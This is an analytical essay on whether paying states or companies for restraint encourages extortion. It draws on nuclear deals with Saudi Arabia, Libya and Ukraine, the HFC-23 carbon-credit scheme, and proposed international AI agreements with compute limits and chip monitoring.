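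Under most such agreements, the partner is expected to accept the Additional Protocol, which gives IAEA inspectors wider access, including to undeclared sites. The U.S.-Saudi agreement replaces it with an arrangement that covers only facilities under the agreement. According to AGSI's *Congress and the U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal* (2026), the agreement will probably take effect in December, although the new Congress could obstruct it.

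The concession resembles what Saudi Arabia threatened to take in 2015. But Iran's known enrichment plants were in ruins by July 2026, so Saudi Arabia had less to match than at any time in the past decade. Volpe traces its bargaining power to its influence on oil prices, its arms purchases, its freedom to turn to Russia or China, and the American wish for it to recognize Israel. Trump's condition supports this explanation. ABC News' *Trump administration sends Saudi nuclear deal to Congress* (2026) reported that, according to the administration, cooperation will go ahead only if Saudi Arabia joins the Abraham Accords, under which several Arab states recognized Israel, though the agreement's text contains no such condition. If the administration had mainly wanted nuclear restraint, it would have asked for stricter inspection rather than a change in policy toward Israel.

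The agreement could still encourage extortion, because it would help a state acquire the capacity it could later threaten to misuse. Volpe warned in 2024 that if Washington supported Saudi enrichment, it would have to make further concessions to keep the kingdom from moving toward a bomb, and would face similar requests from South Korea and perhaps Poland. South Korea won its promise of support eight months before the Saudi signing.

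### Who may be next

In *Toward a More Proliferated World* (2020), Brewer, Goldenberg and colleagues examined South Korea, Saudi Arabia and Turkey as possible proliferators. They expected states to seek nuclear technology partly for bargaining leverage, but said this motive is hard to separate from a real fear that the United States will abandon them, and that the balance between the two can change over time.

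That fear has since spread. Dalton (2026) lists Germany, Japan, Poland and South Korea among the American allies now debating a bomb, and notes that officials had for decades worried mainly about adversaries such as Iraq and Libya. Semafor's *Nuclear proliferation gathers pace globally* (2026) reports that in February 2026 Poland's president called for an independent nuclear capability against Russia.

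These countries did not need the North Korean deals to give them the idea of using a possible bomb as leverage. They doubt American protection, and an ally that expects to be abandoned says the same things in public as one that wants a better offer. The tactic also works only if the United States objects to its allies having the bomb. In 2016 Trump called Japanese and South Korean nuclear weapons inevitable and possibly beneficial, and CSIS's *Friendly Proliferation* describes a renewed debate in 2026 over letting some allies have them. If Washington stopped objecting, threatening to build a bomb would give allies no leverage, but more of them might build one.

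### Libya gives up everything

On 19 December 2003 Muammar Gaddafi announced that Libya would abandon its nuclear and chemical weapons programs and its longer-range missiles. Libyan officials had approached Britain and the United States that March, at first offering to give up only the chemical weapons and missiles. Volpe thinks they may not have expected to have to give up the nuclear program as well. In October, Western governments intercepted a ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya, which made the nuclear program hard to deny.

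Libya had little nuclear capability to give up. It had bought a complete centrifuge plant on the black market in the late 1990s, tested a small group of machines in October 2000, and assembled three groups by April 2002, but then took them apart and packed them in boxes. It also had plans for a warhead from the smuggling network of the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan. In January 2004 an American aircraft flew the most sensitive equipment to Tennessee, and a ship carried more in March.

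The United States lifted most of its sanctions that year, which allowed American oil companies to return. In 2006 it restored full diplomatic relations and removed Libya from its list of terrorist sponsors. UN sanctions had already ended in September 2003, after Libya accepted responsibility for the 1988 bombing of an American airliner over Lockerbie, Scotland, and agreed to pay up to $2.7 billion to the victims' families. Much of what Libya gained was therefore a return to its position before it was punished for terrorism. It did not get a treaty promising that nobody would attack it.

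Libya delivered nearly everything at once and then waited years for the benefits. By 2009 it thought they were coming too slowly. That November it stopped a Russian aircraft from collecting its last five kilograms of highly enriched uranium and kept the uranium for another month. The uranium was in spent fuel from a research reactor, and it was the only thing Libya had left to hold back. Gaddafi's son Saif al-Islam complained to the American ambassador that Washington had not kept its side of the bargain, according to embassy cables that WikiLeaks published.

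In February 2011 Libyans rose against Gaddafi. NATO aircraft began bombing his forces in March, and rebels killed him in October. By late March, other governments had already drawn conclusions from what was happening in Libya. On 21 March Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, reminded an audience in Mashhad that Gaddafi had shipped his nuclear equipment to the West, and asked them to compare Libya's position with Iran's. The next day North Korea's foreign ministry called Libya's disarmament "an invasion tactic" that the West had used to coax the country into giving up its defenses.

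In 2018 John Bolton, then Trump's national security adviser, revived the comparison by proposing Libya as the model for North Korea. Choe Son Hui, a North Korean vice foreign minister, replied that her country had paid a heavy price for its weapons in order to avoid Libya's fate. Trump briefly canceled the Singapore summit after reading her statement.

Officials can cite Libya because they believe the lesson or because it helps them negotiate. North Korea had tested two bombs before NATO intervened in Libya, so the intervention cannot explain why North Korea decided to build them. Iran made its largest nuclear concessions four years after Gaddafi's death, but unlike Libya it kept its surplus centrifuges at home.

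Libya also probably would not have had a bomb by 2011. Its centrifuges were in boxes, and Khan's network, which it depended on for parts and advice, collapsed in early 2004. Refusing to disarm might have led to continued sanctions or an air raid. Israel destroyed a secret Syrian reactor in 2007 without starting a war.

### Ukraine's warheads

When the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, Ukraine was left with about 1,900 long-range nuclear warheads, the third-largest arsenal in the world. In 1994 it agreed to send them to Russia and join the NPT. It received fuel for its power reactors, American money to dismantle its missiles, and the Budapest Memorandum, in which Russia, Britain and the United States promised to respect its borders. The last warheads left in 1996. Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and invaded the rest of the country in 2022.

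Ukraine inherited its arsenal, so the payment could not have caused Ukraine to acquire it. The political scientist John Mearsheimer argued in 1993 that Ukraine should keep the weapons because nothing else would reliably deter Russia. But Moscow controlled the launch codes, and Ukraine would have needed years and a great deal of money to take over the warheads and maintain them. Russia and the United States were also pressing Ukraine to give them up. If Ukraine had kept the warheads, Russia might have attacked in the 1990s, or might never have attacked.

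Libya and Ukraine both gave up something they could not quickly rebuild in return for goodwill that other governments could later withdraw. Critics of the Agreed Framework saw the opposite problem, in which North Korea kept its plants while the payers kept paying. Governments cannot take back fuel or cash that a state has already used, but they can break a promise not to attack in any later year.

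The two cases make the reward less valuable to a would-be extorter. They also make the bomb more valuable to a state that fears invasion, which gives it a reason to refuse any offer. A state that concludes it should keep its bomb is less likely to try to sell it, though the result may be no safer. That conclusion also rests on a selective reading of the record. Kazakhstan and Belarus returned their Soviet warheads, South Africa dismantled six bombs of its own, and nobody has invaded any of them.

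In October 2024, President Volodymyr Zelensky said he had told Trump that Ukraine would need either nuclear weapons or membership of an alliance such as NATO. A few hours later, he said that Ukraine was not going to build a bomb.

### Paying every state that abstains

Rewarding every state that does without nuclear weapons would avoid paying only the states that frighten others. The NPT already does this in part, because its richer members promise to help the others use nuclear energy peacefully. The IAEA trains those countries' scientists and supplies equipment for medicine, farming and power.

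Engelhardt's comparison of the two Koreas shows why trading on a possible bomb appeals. South Korea ended up with a modernized army and a nearly unconditional American commitment to its defense. The food, oil and promised reactors for North Korea cost the United States less, and Engelhardt concludes that North Korea asked for no more than South Korea had received. Poor countries that had never frightened Washington received neither package.

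In the earlier inequality, the invented state gained 1.1 by building a program to sell when the chance of payment was 90 percent. Suppose that every abstaining state receives a benefit worth 2, and that building a program forfeits it permanently. The builder then ends up 0.9 worse off than if it had abstained, so it has no reason to start.

But if a deal restores the benefit, the builder loses it only in the 10 percent of cases where nobody pays, so the expected loss is 0.2 and building still gains 0.9. The universal reward would have to be worth 11 to remove that profit. Real deals do restore the benefit. Under the 2015 agreement, for example, other governments would treat Iran's nuclear program like that of any other NPT member without nuclear weapons once Iran had carried out the agreement in full.

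The other difficulty is cost. The NPT has more than 180 members without nuclear weapons, so paying each of them 2 would cost over 360, while buying out one extorter costs 5. A universal reward has to be something that many states can share cheaply, such as knowledge or open trade. Nuclear technology qualifies, but it also helps states build a bomb sooner. By the 1990s South Korea's power reactors had produced a large stock of spent fuel, and Engelhardt cites an estimate that the country could use it to make a crude weapon in nine months.

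The United Arab Emirates accepted a stricter bargain in its 2009 agreement with the United States, giving up enrichment in return for nuclear trade. Saudi Arabia refused to make that commitment permanent, citing its rights under the NPT, according to J Street's *What to Know About the US-Saudi Nuclear Agreement*. The Emirati agreement allows the UAE to ask for new terms if Washington gives a neighbor better ones, and it now has grounds to do so. If the Saudi study leads to an enrichment plant, Saudi Arabia will have done better after holding out and speaking of a bomb than the UAE did after renouncing the technology at the start.

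### The number of weapon programs after 1994

The number of states with weapon programs fell around 1994 and did not return to its earlier level. South Africa had dismantled its bombs, inspectors had taken apart Iraq's program after the 1991 war, and Argentina and Brazil had opened their plants to each other. Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan had sent away their last Soviet warheads by 1996. In a review of a book by political scientist Matthew Fuhrmann, Lodgaard reports that ten countries became nuclear powers between 1939 and 2012. Another ten could make enough fissile material for at least one bomb, and thirteen could make only laboratory quantities.

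Libya comes closest to the pattern that critics predicted. In July 1995, nine months after the Agreed Framework, it decided to revive its nuclear work, and eight years later it traded the program away. But Libya had wanted a bomb since the 1970s, and it offered to give up its other weapons first. It also hid the new plant, whereas a program built to sell would have been easier to find.

Syria, the clearest newcomer, began building its reactor in about 2001, also in secret, and asked nobody for payment. American officials said in 2008 that North Korea had helped, and that the two countries' nuclear cooperation had probably begun as early as 1997. If that is right, North Korea was selling nuclear expertise abroad while it collected oil for freezing its reactors at home. That would be evidence of a flaw in the 1994 deal, which paid only for restraint inside North Korea, but Syria was not copying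 North Korea's demand for payment.

The fall in the number of programs does not show that the payments were harmless either. The Cold War had ended, suppliers had tightened their export controls, and inspectors had become better at finding hidden plants after their failure in Iraq. These changes would have reduced the number of programs, so payments could have encouraged some while the total still fell.

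New programs are also too rare for a simple count to be good evidence of whether payments encourage them. Suppose we would expect one new program over 30 years if nobody had ever paid, and that payments doubled the expected number to two. If programs start at random, the chance of seeing exactly one is 37 percent without the doubling and 27 percent with it. An observer who saw only Syria's program would have learned almost nothing about whether payments had doubled the expected number.

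## Payments for destroying a greenhouse gas

Chemical factories provide better evidence than states on whether paying to remove something encourages its production. From 2006 a United Nations scheme paid 19 factories to destroy a waste gas, and auditors checked their records of how much they made and burned. The factories destroyed the gas, but some made extra so they could be paid to destroy it.

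### Why a waste gas earned money

HFC-23 is a by-product of making HCFC-22, a refrigerant and raw material for Teflon. A plant makes roughly 1.5 to 4 tons of HFC-23 for every 100 tons of HCFC-22. Careful operation can lower that rate, but not to zero. HFC-23 stays in the atmosphere for more than two centuries, and the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, counted one ton of it as 11,700 tons of carbon dioxide. Before the payments began, the main producers in rich countries captured and burned the gas voluntarily, while those in developing countries released it.

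The treaty's Clean Development Mechanism (CDM) gave projects in developing countries one credit for each ton of carbon dioxide, or its equivalent, that they kept out of the air. Governments and companies in rich countries bought the credits, and each credit allowed the buyer to emit an extra ton. If a credit did not represent a real reduction, the trade raised total emissions.

A plant's reduction is the difference between what it emitted and its baseline, which is what it would have emitted without the scheme. Auditors could measure actual emissions, and the furnaces destroyed more than 99.9 percent of the gas that reached them, but nobody could measure the baseline.

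### One plant's accounts

One plant's application to the scheme, on the CDM Executive Board's *Project Design Document Form (CDM PDD)*, assumed 18,106.5 tons of HCFC-22 a year and a waste rate of 1.64 percent. These figures match those of the Changshu Haike plant in China. The table uses a price of €10 a credit and a destruction cost of €0.17 a credit, both from the Environmental Investigation Agency's *Massive climate subsidies for HFCs industry to continue*. It also uses the late 2005 wholesale price for HCFC-22, €1.60 a kilogram.

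| Item | Calculation | Result for one year |
|---|---|---|
| HFC-23 made and destroyed | 18,106.5 t × 1.64% | 297 t |
| Credits earned | 297 × 11,700 | 3.47 million |
| Income from credits | 3.47 million × €10 | €34.7 million |
| Cost of destruction | 3.47 million × €0.17 | €0.6 million |
| Income from selling HCFC-22 | 18,106.5 t × €1,600 | €29.0 million |

Before tax, destroying the waste earned more than selling the product. China took 65 percent of the credit income in tax, but the remaining €12 million or so was still about 20 times the cost of destruction. In 2008 credit prices rose above €24, according to Carbon Pulse's *HFC-23 CDM projects may not be that bad after all, study suggests*. At that price the waste would have earned as much as the product even after the tax. A plant with a waste rate of 3 percent, typical of the scheme, earned even more. At €10 a credit, it earned €3.51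 before tax on the waste from each kilogram of HCFC-22, more than twice the kilogram's sale price.

### The limits on what plants could claim

The CDM's Executive Board, which issued the credits, expected that plants might make gas in order to destroy it. Its 2005 rules therefore limited what a plant could claim:

- A plant could join only if it had operated for at least three years between 2000 and 2004.
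- It could earn credits only on HCFC-22 output up to its highest annual output in those years.
- It could claim a waste rate no higher than its lowest annual rate in those years, or 3 percent if that was lower.

The cut-off date discouraged people from building new plants to collect payments. Munnings, Leard and Bento (2016) point out in *The Net Emissions Impact of HFC-23 Offset Projects* that the scheme never paid for new plants, although many people believed it did. But new plants kept releasing HFC-23, and the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, counted seven or eight of them in China. China pushed to have them admitted to the scheme, and the European Union opposed it. The date also gave owners a reason to keep old plants running, because a cleaner replacement would not have qualified for payments.

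The baseline years for the limits on output and waste ran to the end of 2004, but the scheme's interest in HFC-23 became public in 2003, so plants had time to raise their figures. Munnings and colleagues credit the legal scholar Michael Wara with the first evidence that they did. Over the baseline period, the plants that joined raised their HCFC-22 output by about 50 percent, while analysts had forecast 33 percent for the industry in developing countries. Fourteen of the 19 had their highest output in the final year. But demand was also growing fast, and some plants had switched to HCFC-22 from older refrigerants, so the growth only suggests that plants raised output to get higher limits.

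### What the plants did once they were paid

Schneider (2011), in *Perverse incentives under the CDM*, examined what the plants did after they joined. Carbon Market Watch's *Revision to AM0001 to address methodological issues* (2010), a campaign group's request for new rules, sets out the evidence from 163 monitoring reports. Before the scheme, the plants' waste rates varied a good deal from year to year. Once credits were available, 11 plants kept their rates at or just above their limits. A plant earned nothing extra by exceeding its limit but lost credits if it fell below, so it had a reason not to reduce its waste any further.

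Two plants used up their yearly allowance early and could not earn credits for a whole reporting period. Both made less waste per ton of product during that period. The CDM Methodologies Panel's *Note on AM0001 "Incineration of HFC 23 Waste Streams"* records that the waste rate at one of them, Changshu Haike, averaged 1.1 percent from December 2008 to April 2009, while its output of HCFC-22 stayed normal. When the plant could earn credits, its rate was above 1.64 percent. If it would have run at 1.1 percent without the scheme, a third of its credits, worth about €11 million a year, paid for gas it made only because of the credits.

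The panel also found that 12 plants stopped making HCFC-22 when they reached their output limit. One ran at 15 to 20 tons a day until it reached the limit, shut down in April 2008, and started again on 1 May, the first day of its next crediting year. The timing suggests that it was producing for the credits rather than for customers, although a plant might also schedule its annual maintenance then. Six others produced beyond their limits, and some plants burned the extra gas without being paid. The CDM Executive Board's *Executive summary of Methodology Panel Report on HFC-23 Issues (AM0001)*, from November 2010, concluded that the accusations were correct for some plants but not all. It could not determine accurately enough which plants had received too many credits.

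Munnings and colleagues argue that the scheme may have done no net harm. Because the limits stayed at early-2000s levels, plants that would have grown anyway destroyed some of their gas without earning credits. The study covered 12 plants from 2006 to 2013. In its middle estimate, the plants earned credits for 5,926 tons of HFC-23 that they would not have emitted without the scheme, and destroyed 5,941 tons that earned no credits. Under other assumptions about growth, the scheme's effect on emissions ranges from a net increase equivalent to 118 million tons of carbon dioxide to a net decrease of 503 million.

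The middle estimate takes each plant's emissions in 2002 and raises them by 4.6 percent a year until 2007. This assumes that plants would have cut their waste rates only a little without the scheme, although Changshu Haike apparently could have cut its rate. Larger cuts would mean less unpaid destruction and more false credits.

### Russia removes the limits

The limits did not always apply at two Russian factories that earned credits for destroying HFC-23 and sulphur hexafluoride, another waste gas with an even higher warming factor. The credits came from Joint Implementation, a scheme similar to the CDM for countries that had their own emission targets under the Kyoto Protocol. The two main projects applied the CDM's limits at first, but dropped them in June 2011 and backdated the change to January 2010. A third project never had any limits.

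*Has Joint Implementation reduced GHG emissions?* (Kollmuss, Schneider and Zhezherin, 2015) compares the factories' waste before and after they could earn credits without limits. In the main projects, waste rose abruptly to record levels in the second quarter of 2011. Most of the increase came from more waste per unit of product, so demand for the product does not explain it. About 28 to 33 million credits, or 66 to 79 percent of all credits for the periods without limits, were excess. This is the strongest evidence that payment increased the waste, because it compares the same factories under different rules. It also suggests that the CDM's limits, though flawed, had prevented larger increases in waste.

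The auditing was poor too. The original project documents said that the factories had been burning part of their HFC-23 before the scheme, but the 2011 versions said that they had burned none. A different auditing firm confirmed each account. Some later reports showed more gas destroyed than made.

### Tighter rules and a charge of ransom

The board suspended its HFC-23 rules in 2010, according to Carbon Market Watch (2011). In November 2011 it lowered the highest waste rate that could earn credits to 1 percent. According to the Environmental Investigation Agency's *Massive Climate Subsidies to Super Greenhouse Gas Industry to Continue* (2011), this cut the number of credits by two-thirds but still left plants with a reason to overproduce. Carbon Market Watch had asked for a limit of 0.2 percent. The table shows the difference for each kilogram of HCFC-22, at €10 a credit and before tax.

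| Highest waste rate that earns credits | Credit income per kilogram | Share of the product's €1.60 price |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | €3.51 | 219% |
| 1% | €1.17 | 73% |
| 0.2% | €0.23 | 15% |

No plant can get its waste rate down to 0.2 percent by running its process better, so all of them would exceed that limit and none would gain by making more waste. Destruction would still have been profitable. Changshu Haike would have earned about €4.2 million before tax for burning all its gas, at a cost of €0.6 million.

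The European Union had meanwhile decided to bar companies in its carbon market from using HFC-23 credits starting in May 2013, and New Zealand's market stopped accepting them in December 2012. In November 2011 Xie Fei, an official at the fund that received China's tax on the credits, told a Bloomberg reporter that producers would stop burning the gas if trading ended. The Environmental Investigation Agency's *China threat to vent super greenhouse gases in bid to extort billions* called this blackmail. In Meng's *Struggle over "super" greenhouse gas*, Xie said that he had only passed on the companies' views and that "It was not a threat."

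Whether the plants' demand was extortion depends on the baseline. Chinese plants had released the gas before the scheme, so releasing it again would only have been a return to normal. Judged by what they ought to do, they were demanding money to stop causing harm they could easily afford to prevent. Clare Perry of the Environmental Investigation Agency told Meng that China's HFC-23 credits were worth more than €1.6 billion even at that week's record low price, while destroying the gas had cost an estimated €43.5 million.

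In July 2011, Calel argued in *Perverse incentives under the CDM* that the board could not credibly refuse to pay, even if it knew the true baseline. In his model, a company first decides whether to start a plant that would be unprofitable without credits. Once the plant is running, the board can either issue credits and have the gas destroyed, or refuse and let the plant release it. Because the company knows the board prefers destruction, it starts the plant.

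But the board did cut the credits four months later, and Europe refused them completely. They could do so partly because each credit allowed a buyer to emit another ton, so refusing credits did not raise total emissions. Calel's model leaves this out. A government asked for cash to close a reactor is worse off if it refuses and the reactor keeps running, so his argument fits arms deals better than carbon credits. Calel also suggested paying for destruction directly from an international fund. If the fund covered only the cost of destruction, the company in his model would have no reason to start the plant.

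### When destruction became a duty

In 2015 China and India, which now make most of the world's HCFC-22, began programs to cut HFC-23 emissions. In *Increase in global emissions of HFC-23 despite near-total expected reductions*, Stanley, Say and colleagues (2020) calculated that these measures should have reduced global emissions by 87 percent between 2014 and 2017. Instead, atmospheric measurements showed that emissions reached a record 15,900 tons in 2018.

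Since 2020 the Kigali Amendment to the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer, has required its members to destroy HFC-23 as far as practicable. Adam, Western and colleagues, in *Emissions of HFC-23 do not reflect commitments made under the Kigali Amendment*, found that emissions peaked at 17.3 thousand tons in 2019 and fell to 14.0 thousand in 2023. The 2023 emissions were equivalent to about 200 million tons of carbon dioxide and were five times what countries had reported for 2021. The treaty's scientific advisers, in the *Report of the Scientific Assessment Panel* (2025), estimated the unexplained emissions in 2023 at 11.4 to 12.8 thousand tons. McKenna and Pike (2025), in *Nations Still Emit Banned Climate Pollutant HFC-23*, report that researchers traced 40 percent of global emissions to eastern China.

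The end of the payments cannot explain all of this, because the newer plants had never been paid and production of HCFC-22 for making Teflon had grown. But requiring plants to destroy the gas, instead of paying them to, also changed their incentive to report it. A plant in the credit scheme earned more by reporting more waste, up to its limit, whereas a plant that reports releasing gas under the treaty admits that it did not destroy it.

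### When the seller controls the baseline

Governments that bargain over nuclear programs can also inflate a baseline. Iran expanded its program so much before the 2015 deal that even after a large, confirmed cut it had more centrifuges than it had offered to accept in 2005. The 1994 deal with North Korea counted the output of reactors that the country had not finished. In both cases the payer could check what the state gave up, but the state's own building plans had set the baseline.

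The HFC-23 scheme suggests three remedies. A payer can use a baseline from before anyone expected payment, which the CDM failed to do when it included 2004. It can set a fixed ceiling that the seller cannot influence, as the 2015 deal did for Iran's enriched uranium. It can also keep the payment close to the cost of stopping, so that increasing the danger brings little or no profit. This last remedy is hard to apply when a state wants security or recognition, because neither has an obvious monetary value.

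The comparison overstates how easily a government could do the same. A plant could make more waste by adjusting its process, at almost no cost and with no risk of punishment, and could work out its payment in advance from a published formula. In the inequality for building a program to sell, *c* was therefore close to zero and *q* close to one. A state faces far higher costs and cannot know what anyone will offer. It may also want the weapon, whereas no company wanted HFC-23 for its own sake.

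A company that bought a false credit could still use it to meet its legal limit, so it had little reason to check whether the reduction was real. A government paying for nuclear restraint has a stronger reason to question the baseline, because it faces the danger itself if the promise is false.

China could also have ordered its plants to burn the gas, and its tax on the credits would have covered the cost many times over. Other governments have much less power over a state that enriches uranium.

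## Paying for restraint in AI

Researchers have proposed several international agreements to limit AI, some of which would reward states for joining. If the objection to the nuclear deals also applies to AI, such rewards could lead a state to develop a dangerous AI capability, or come close to one, so that it could ask other governments to pay it to stop. There is no well-known case of a government doing this. The closest real bargains concern AI chips, which governments trade for investment, minerals and security promises.

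### What a state could threaten

Training an AI model takes enormous numbers of calculations on specialized chips, which adjust billions of numerical settings, called weights, until the model performs well. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough chips can then run the model. A state with a capable model could threaten to use it, for example to break into other countries' power grids. It could also threaten to publish the weights, which would irreversibly give criminals the same ability, or to keep training stronger models that other governments fear nobody could control.

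In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) start from the fear of losing control of AI. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a California nonprofit, and define superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. They write that many experts put the chance that future AI causes human extinction at around 10 percent.

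A threat to keep training resembles the brinkmanship that Schwarz and Sonin modeled, because each larger model adds some risk and the state can stop at any point. Publishing the weights is more like using a bomb, because a state can do it only once for each model and then has nothing left to withhold.

### What the proposals offer

Most proposals limit training by the number of calculations it uses, measured in floating-point operations. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews the proposals published since 2023, finds suggested thresholds from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ operations, a ten-thousandfold range, and recommends a treaty of its own. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) would have an international body certify whole countries instead of companies. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*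 (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025) surveys ways to spread the gains from AI, some of which could depend on following safety rules. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) assumes a computing limit and considers how the agreement should end.

| Proposal | What a member does | What a member gets | What outsiders face |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trager and colleagues | Regulates its AI companies to an agreed standard | Trade in AI products and chips with other certified states | Import bans, and possibly no chips |
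| Dennis and colleagues | Follows safety standards, in the conditional versions | Computing power, access to models, or a share of profits | No share of those benefits |
| Scholefield and colleagues | Pauses models that government auditors find too risky | No reward among the recommended terms | No penalty among the recommended terms |
| Scher and colleagues | Bans training above 10²⁴ operations, bans some research, and puts its chips under monitoring | Security, and AI infrastructure for permitted uses | Chip export controls, sanctions, possibly disruption of their projects |
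| Finke | Accepts a computing limit for five years | Continued trade and a good reputation | Pressure to sign |

Under Hillel Steiner's ranking of threats and offers, the market-access scheme is a threat to some countries and may be partly an offer to others. It is a threat to a state that now trades freely, because the costs of regulation would leave that state worse off as a certified member, and exclusion would leave it worse off still. For China, which American export controls cut off from the best chips, the scheme might mix an offer with a threat, because China could gain on balance if certification restored its access. Neither state could collect more by making its AI more dangerous, because every certified member would get the same terms.

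Trager and colleagues would also make enforcement a condition of certification. A state that kept trading with outsiders would lose its own certificate, so members could stop enforcing the rules only by acting together. The snapback clause in the 2015 Iran deal worked similarly.

Dennis and colleagues focus mainly on countries that do not build the most advanced AI. These countries may reject or ignore common standards if they think the rules would hold back their own industries. Access to AI could give them a reason to join and comply. The report's model is Atoms for Peace, the 1950s American program that shared civilian nuclear technology. But India made the plutonium for its first nuclear test, in 1974, in a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use.

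The sums offered so far are small. Dennis and colleagues mention an American pledge of $100 million for AI in developing countries, and nearly $8 million that the US export bank lent or guaranteed between 2020 and 2023 for foreign purchases of American AI. They also explain why a larger program might backfire. A country has less reason to race if it expects a share of the winner's gains, but receiving the technology itself may bring it close enough to the leaders to think it can win.

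The reward a country gets for joining a treaty depends on whether it has something others want. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), by Girish Sastry and colleagues, says that many treaties amount to a deal, and describes one on biological diversity as roughly a payment for genetic resources. Countries with rare plants can sell access to them. Most countries without advanced AI can offer only their consent, which is worth little to others unless they could plausibly build something dangerous.

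### Rewards and penalties in a model race

*Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) compares rewards with penalties in a mathematical model. Two developers compete for a large prize. A developer that takes safety precautions pays for them and moves at speed 1. One that skips them moves at a higher speed, *s*, but risks a disaster that wipes out its gains. Over time, developers copy whichever strategy does better.

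If skipping precautions makes a developer 1.5 times as fast (*s* = 1.5), developers choose safety without any incentive when the risk of disaster is above about 78 percent (1 − 1/(3*s*)). Below about 33 percent (1 − 1/*s*), recklessness is better for both developers and society, as the model measures welfare. Incentives are needed only between those figures, where everyone would do better if all were safe, but recklessness spreads.

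In the model, a safe developer can give up some of its own speed to slow a reckless rival or help a safe one. If the prize is large, a penalty strong enough to halt the rival makes safety the winning strategy throughout the middle range, although it also halts the developer that imposes it. Penalties can also hold back useful innovation. Rewards avoid that problem, and under some conditions they speed up development while keeping it safe.

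The model can't test for extortion, because no developer in it can act recklessly in order to be bought off. Rewards go only to developers that behaved safely in the previous round. The reward is also extra speed, which a government paying for a halt would not want to supply.

### Who would build AI in order to sell a halt?

Leading AI powers would have their programs even if nobody offered to pay them to stop, so by Nozick's test a payment would not create the danger. Companies earn money from AI, armies want it, and the American and Chinese governments both call AI leadership a national priority.

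The earlier inequality for building a program to sell can include this. Let *V* be what the program is worth to a state that keeps it. Building is then worthwhile if

*qR* + (1 − *q*)(*V* − *P*) − *c* > 0.

If *V* is 20 for a leading AI power, and the cost of building, *c*, stays at 3 and the punishment, *P*, at 4, the state gains 13 by building even with no chance of payment. It will sell a halt only for more than 16, the amount it would keep by refusing. An expected 90 percent chance of an offer of 17 raises its gain from building only to 13.9. The prospect of payment therefore barely affects its decision to build, but the payment has to be more than three times the 5 that tempted the state with no use for its own program.

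Without payment, a state that values the same program at only 2 would lose 5 by building it. If it expects any payment to match the 17 that went to the leader, building becomes worthwhile once the chance of payment passes 26 percent, compared with 78 percent in the nuclear example. A payment high enough to stop a leader could therefore also attract imitators. A payer that could tell the two states apart would offer the second one very little, but only a government knows how much it values AI, and any government can claim to have great plans.

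Governments could also inflate the baseline, as the refrigerant factories did, because announcing a data center costs much less than starting to build a reactor.

The main barrier for imitators is the cost of getting near the most advanced models, and that cost is falling. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to train a model of a given ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ operations today would take 10²² in a little over four years. Their draft therefore bans research into better training methods as well as large training runs, although they say they regret having to.

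### Counting chips

Anyone paying for a verified outcome needs something inspectors can measure, such as fissile material in nuclear programs. AI chips have some of the same advantages, and Sastry and colleagues call computing power "detectable, excludable, and quantifiable". Only a few companies make advanced chips, and training a leading model takes thousands of them.

Scher and colleagues propose that governments find existing chips, track new ones from the factory, and keep large groups of them in monitored buildings. An unmonitored group could contain at most 16 H100s, Nvidia chips widely used for AI, or their equivalent. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Inspectors would have to approve any training run above 10²² operations, and no run could exceed 10²⁴. The table shows how quickly a hidden group of chips would reach those thresholds, assuming the chips run at half their peak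 speed.

| Hidden chips (H100s) | Approximate cost | Time to 10²² operations | Time to 10²⁴ operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | $0.5 million | 15 days | 4 years |
| 100 | $3 million | 2 days | 8 months |
| 1,000 | $31 million | 6 hours | 23 days |
| 10,000 | $310 million | 34 minutes | 2 days |

The limit of 16 chips makes sense given these figures, but it leaves little room for error. In a country with 500,000 chips, 1,000 hidden chips would be one in every 500. DeepSeek-R1, a leading Chinese model of early 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, which 1,000 chips could perform in about three months.

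Inspectors can also learn less from examining a chip than from examining uranium. The enrichment level of uranium shows how close it is to weapons use, but a chip looks the same whether it runs a hospital's booking system or trains a banned model, so inspectors would have to know what it is computing. Scher and colleagues expect inspectors to need continuing physical access at first, until engineers develop tamper-resistant monitors for the chips.

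*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) proposes such a monitor, a secure processor inside each device that can prove what the chip has done or prevent it from breaking agreed rules. Governments would have to watch the factories too. Aarne and Petrie suggest closely examining about one in every thousand finished devices. At that rate, inspectors would have a 63 percent chance of catching at least one device in a batch of 1,000 that had been tampered with, and the batch would also face other checks.

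Research is the hardest part to verify. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies employ about 5,000 technical researchers. They suggest interviewing people who have worked on banned topics, placing auditors in some organizations and offering asylum to whistleblowers. These measures might deter cheating, but none produces a result that a payer could confirm before handing over a reward.

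Under the draft, a member must admit inspectors to a suspected site within 24 hours, but only after every member of the agreement's Executive Council consents. The council would begin with just the United States and China, so either could block an inspection of itself. The draft relies on each country's intelligence agencies to make up for this weakness.

### Stopping and starting again

A state that stops training AI keeps its chips, engineers and model weights, so it can start again within days. A halt is therefore a freeze, and dismantling the program is close to impossible. Nobody can confirm that a government has deleted every copy of a model, because the weights of even a very large one fit on a few portable drives.

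Scher and colleagues concede that leaving chips in place could let a state that breaks the agreement advance quickly. If governments scrapped the chips and the factories that make them, rebuilding might take a decade or more. Scher and colleagues chose the weaker option because they think the agreement is easier to accept if people can keep using the AI they already have.

A freeze needs a stream of rewards, and a stream with a known end date tends to fail early. Finke recommends that the agreement run for five years, with a possible two-year extension, while a new organization works out when it would be safe to relax the limit. Finke recognizes that developers who expect the agreement to lapse could spend its last years preparing for a larger effort. The option to extend helps a little, because no member can be sure which year will be the last.

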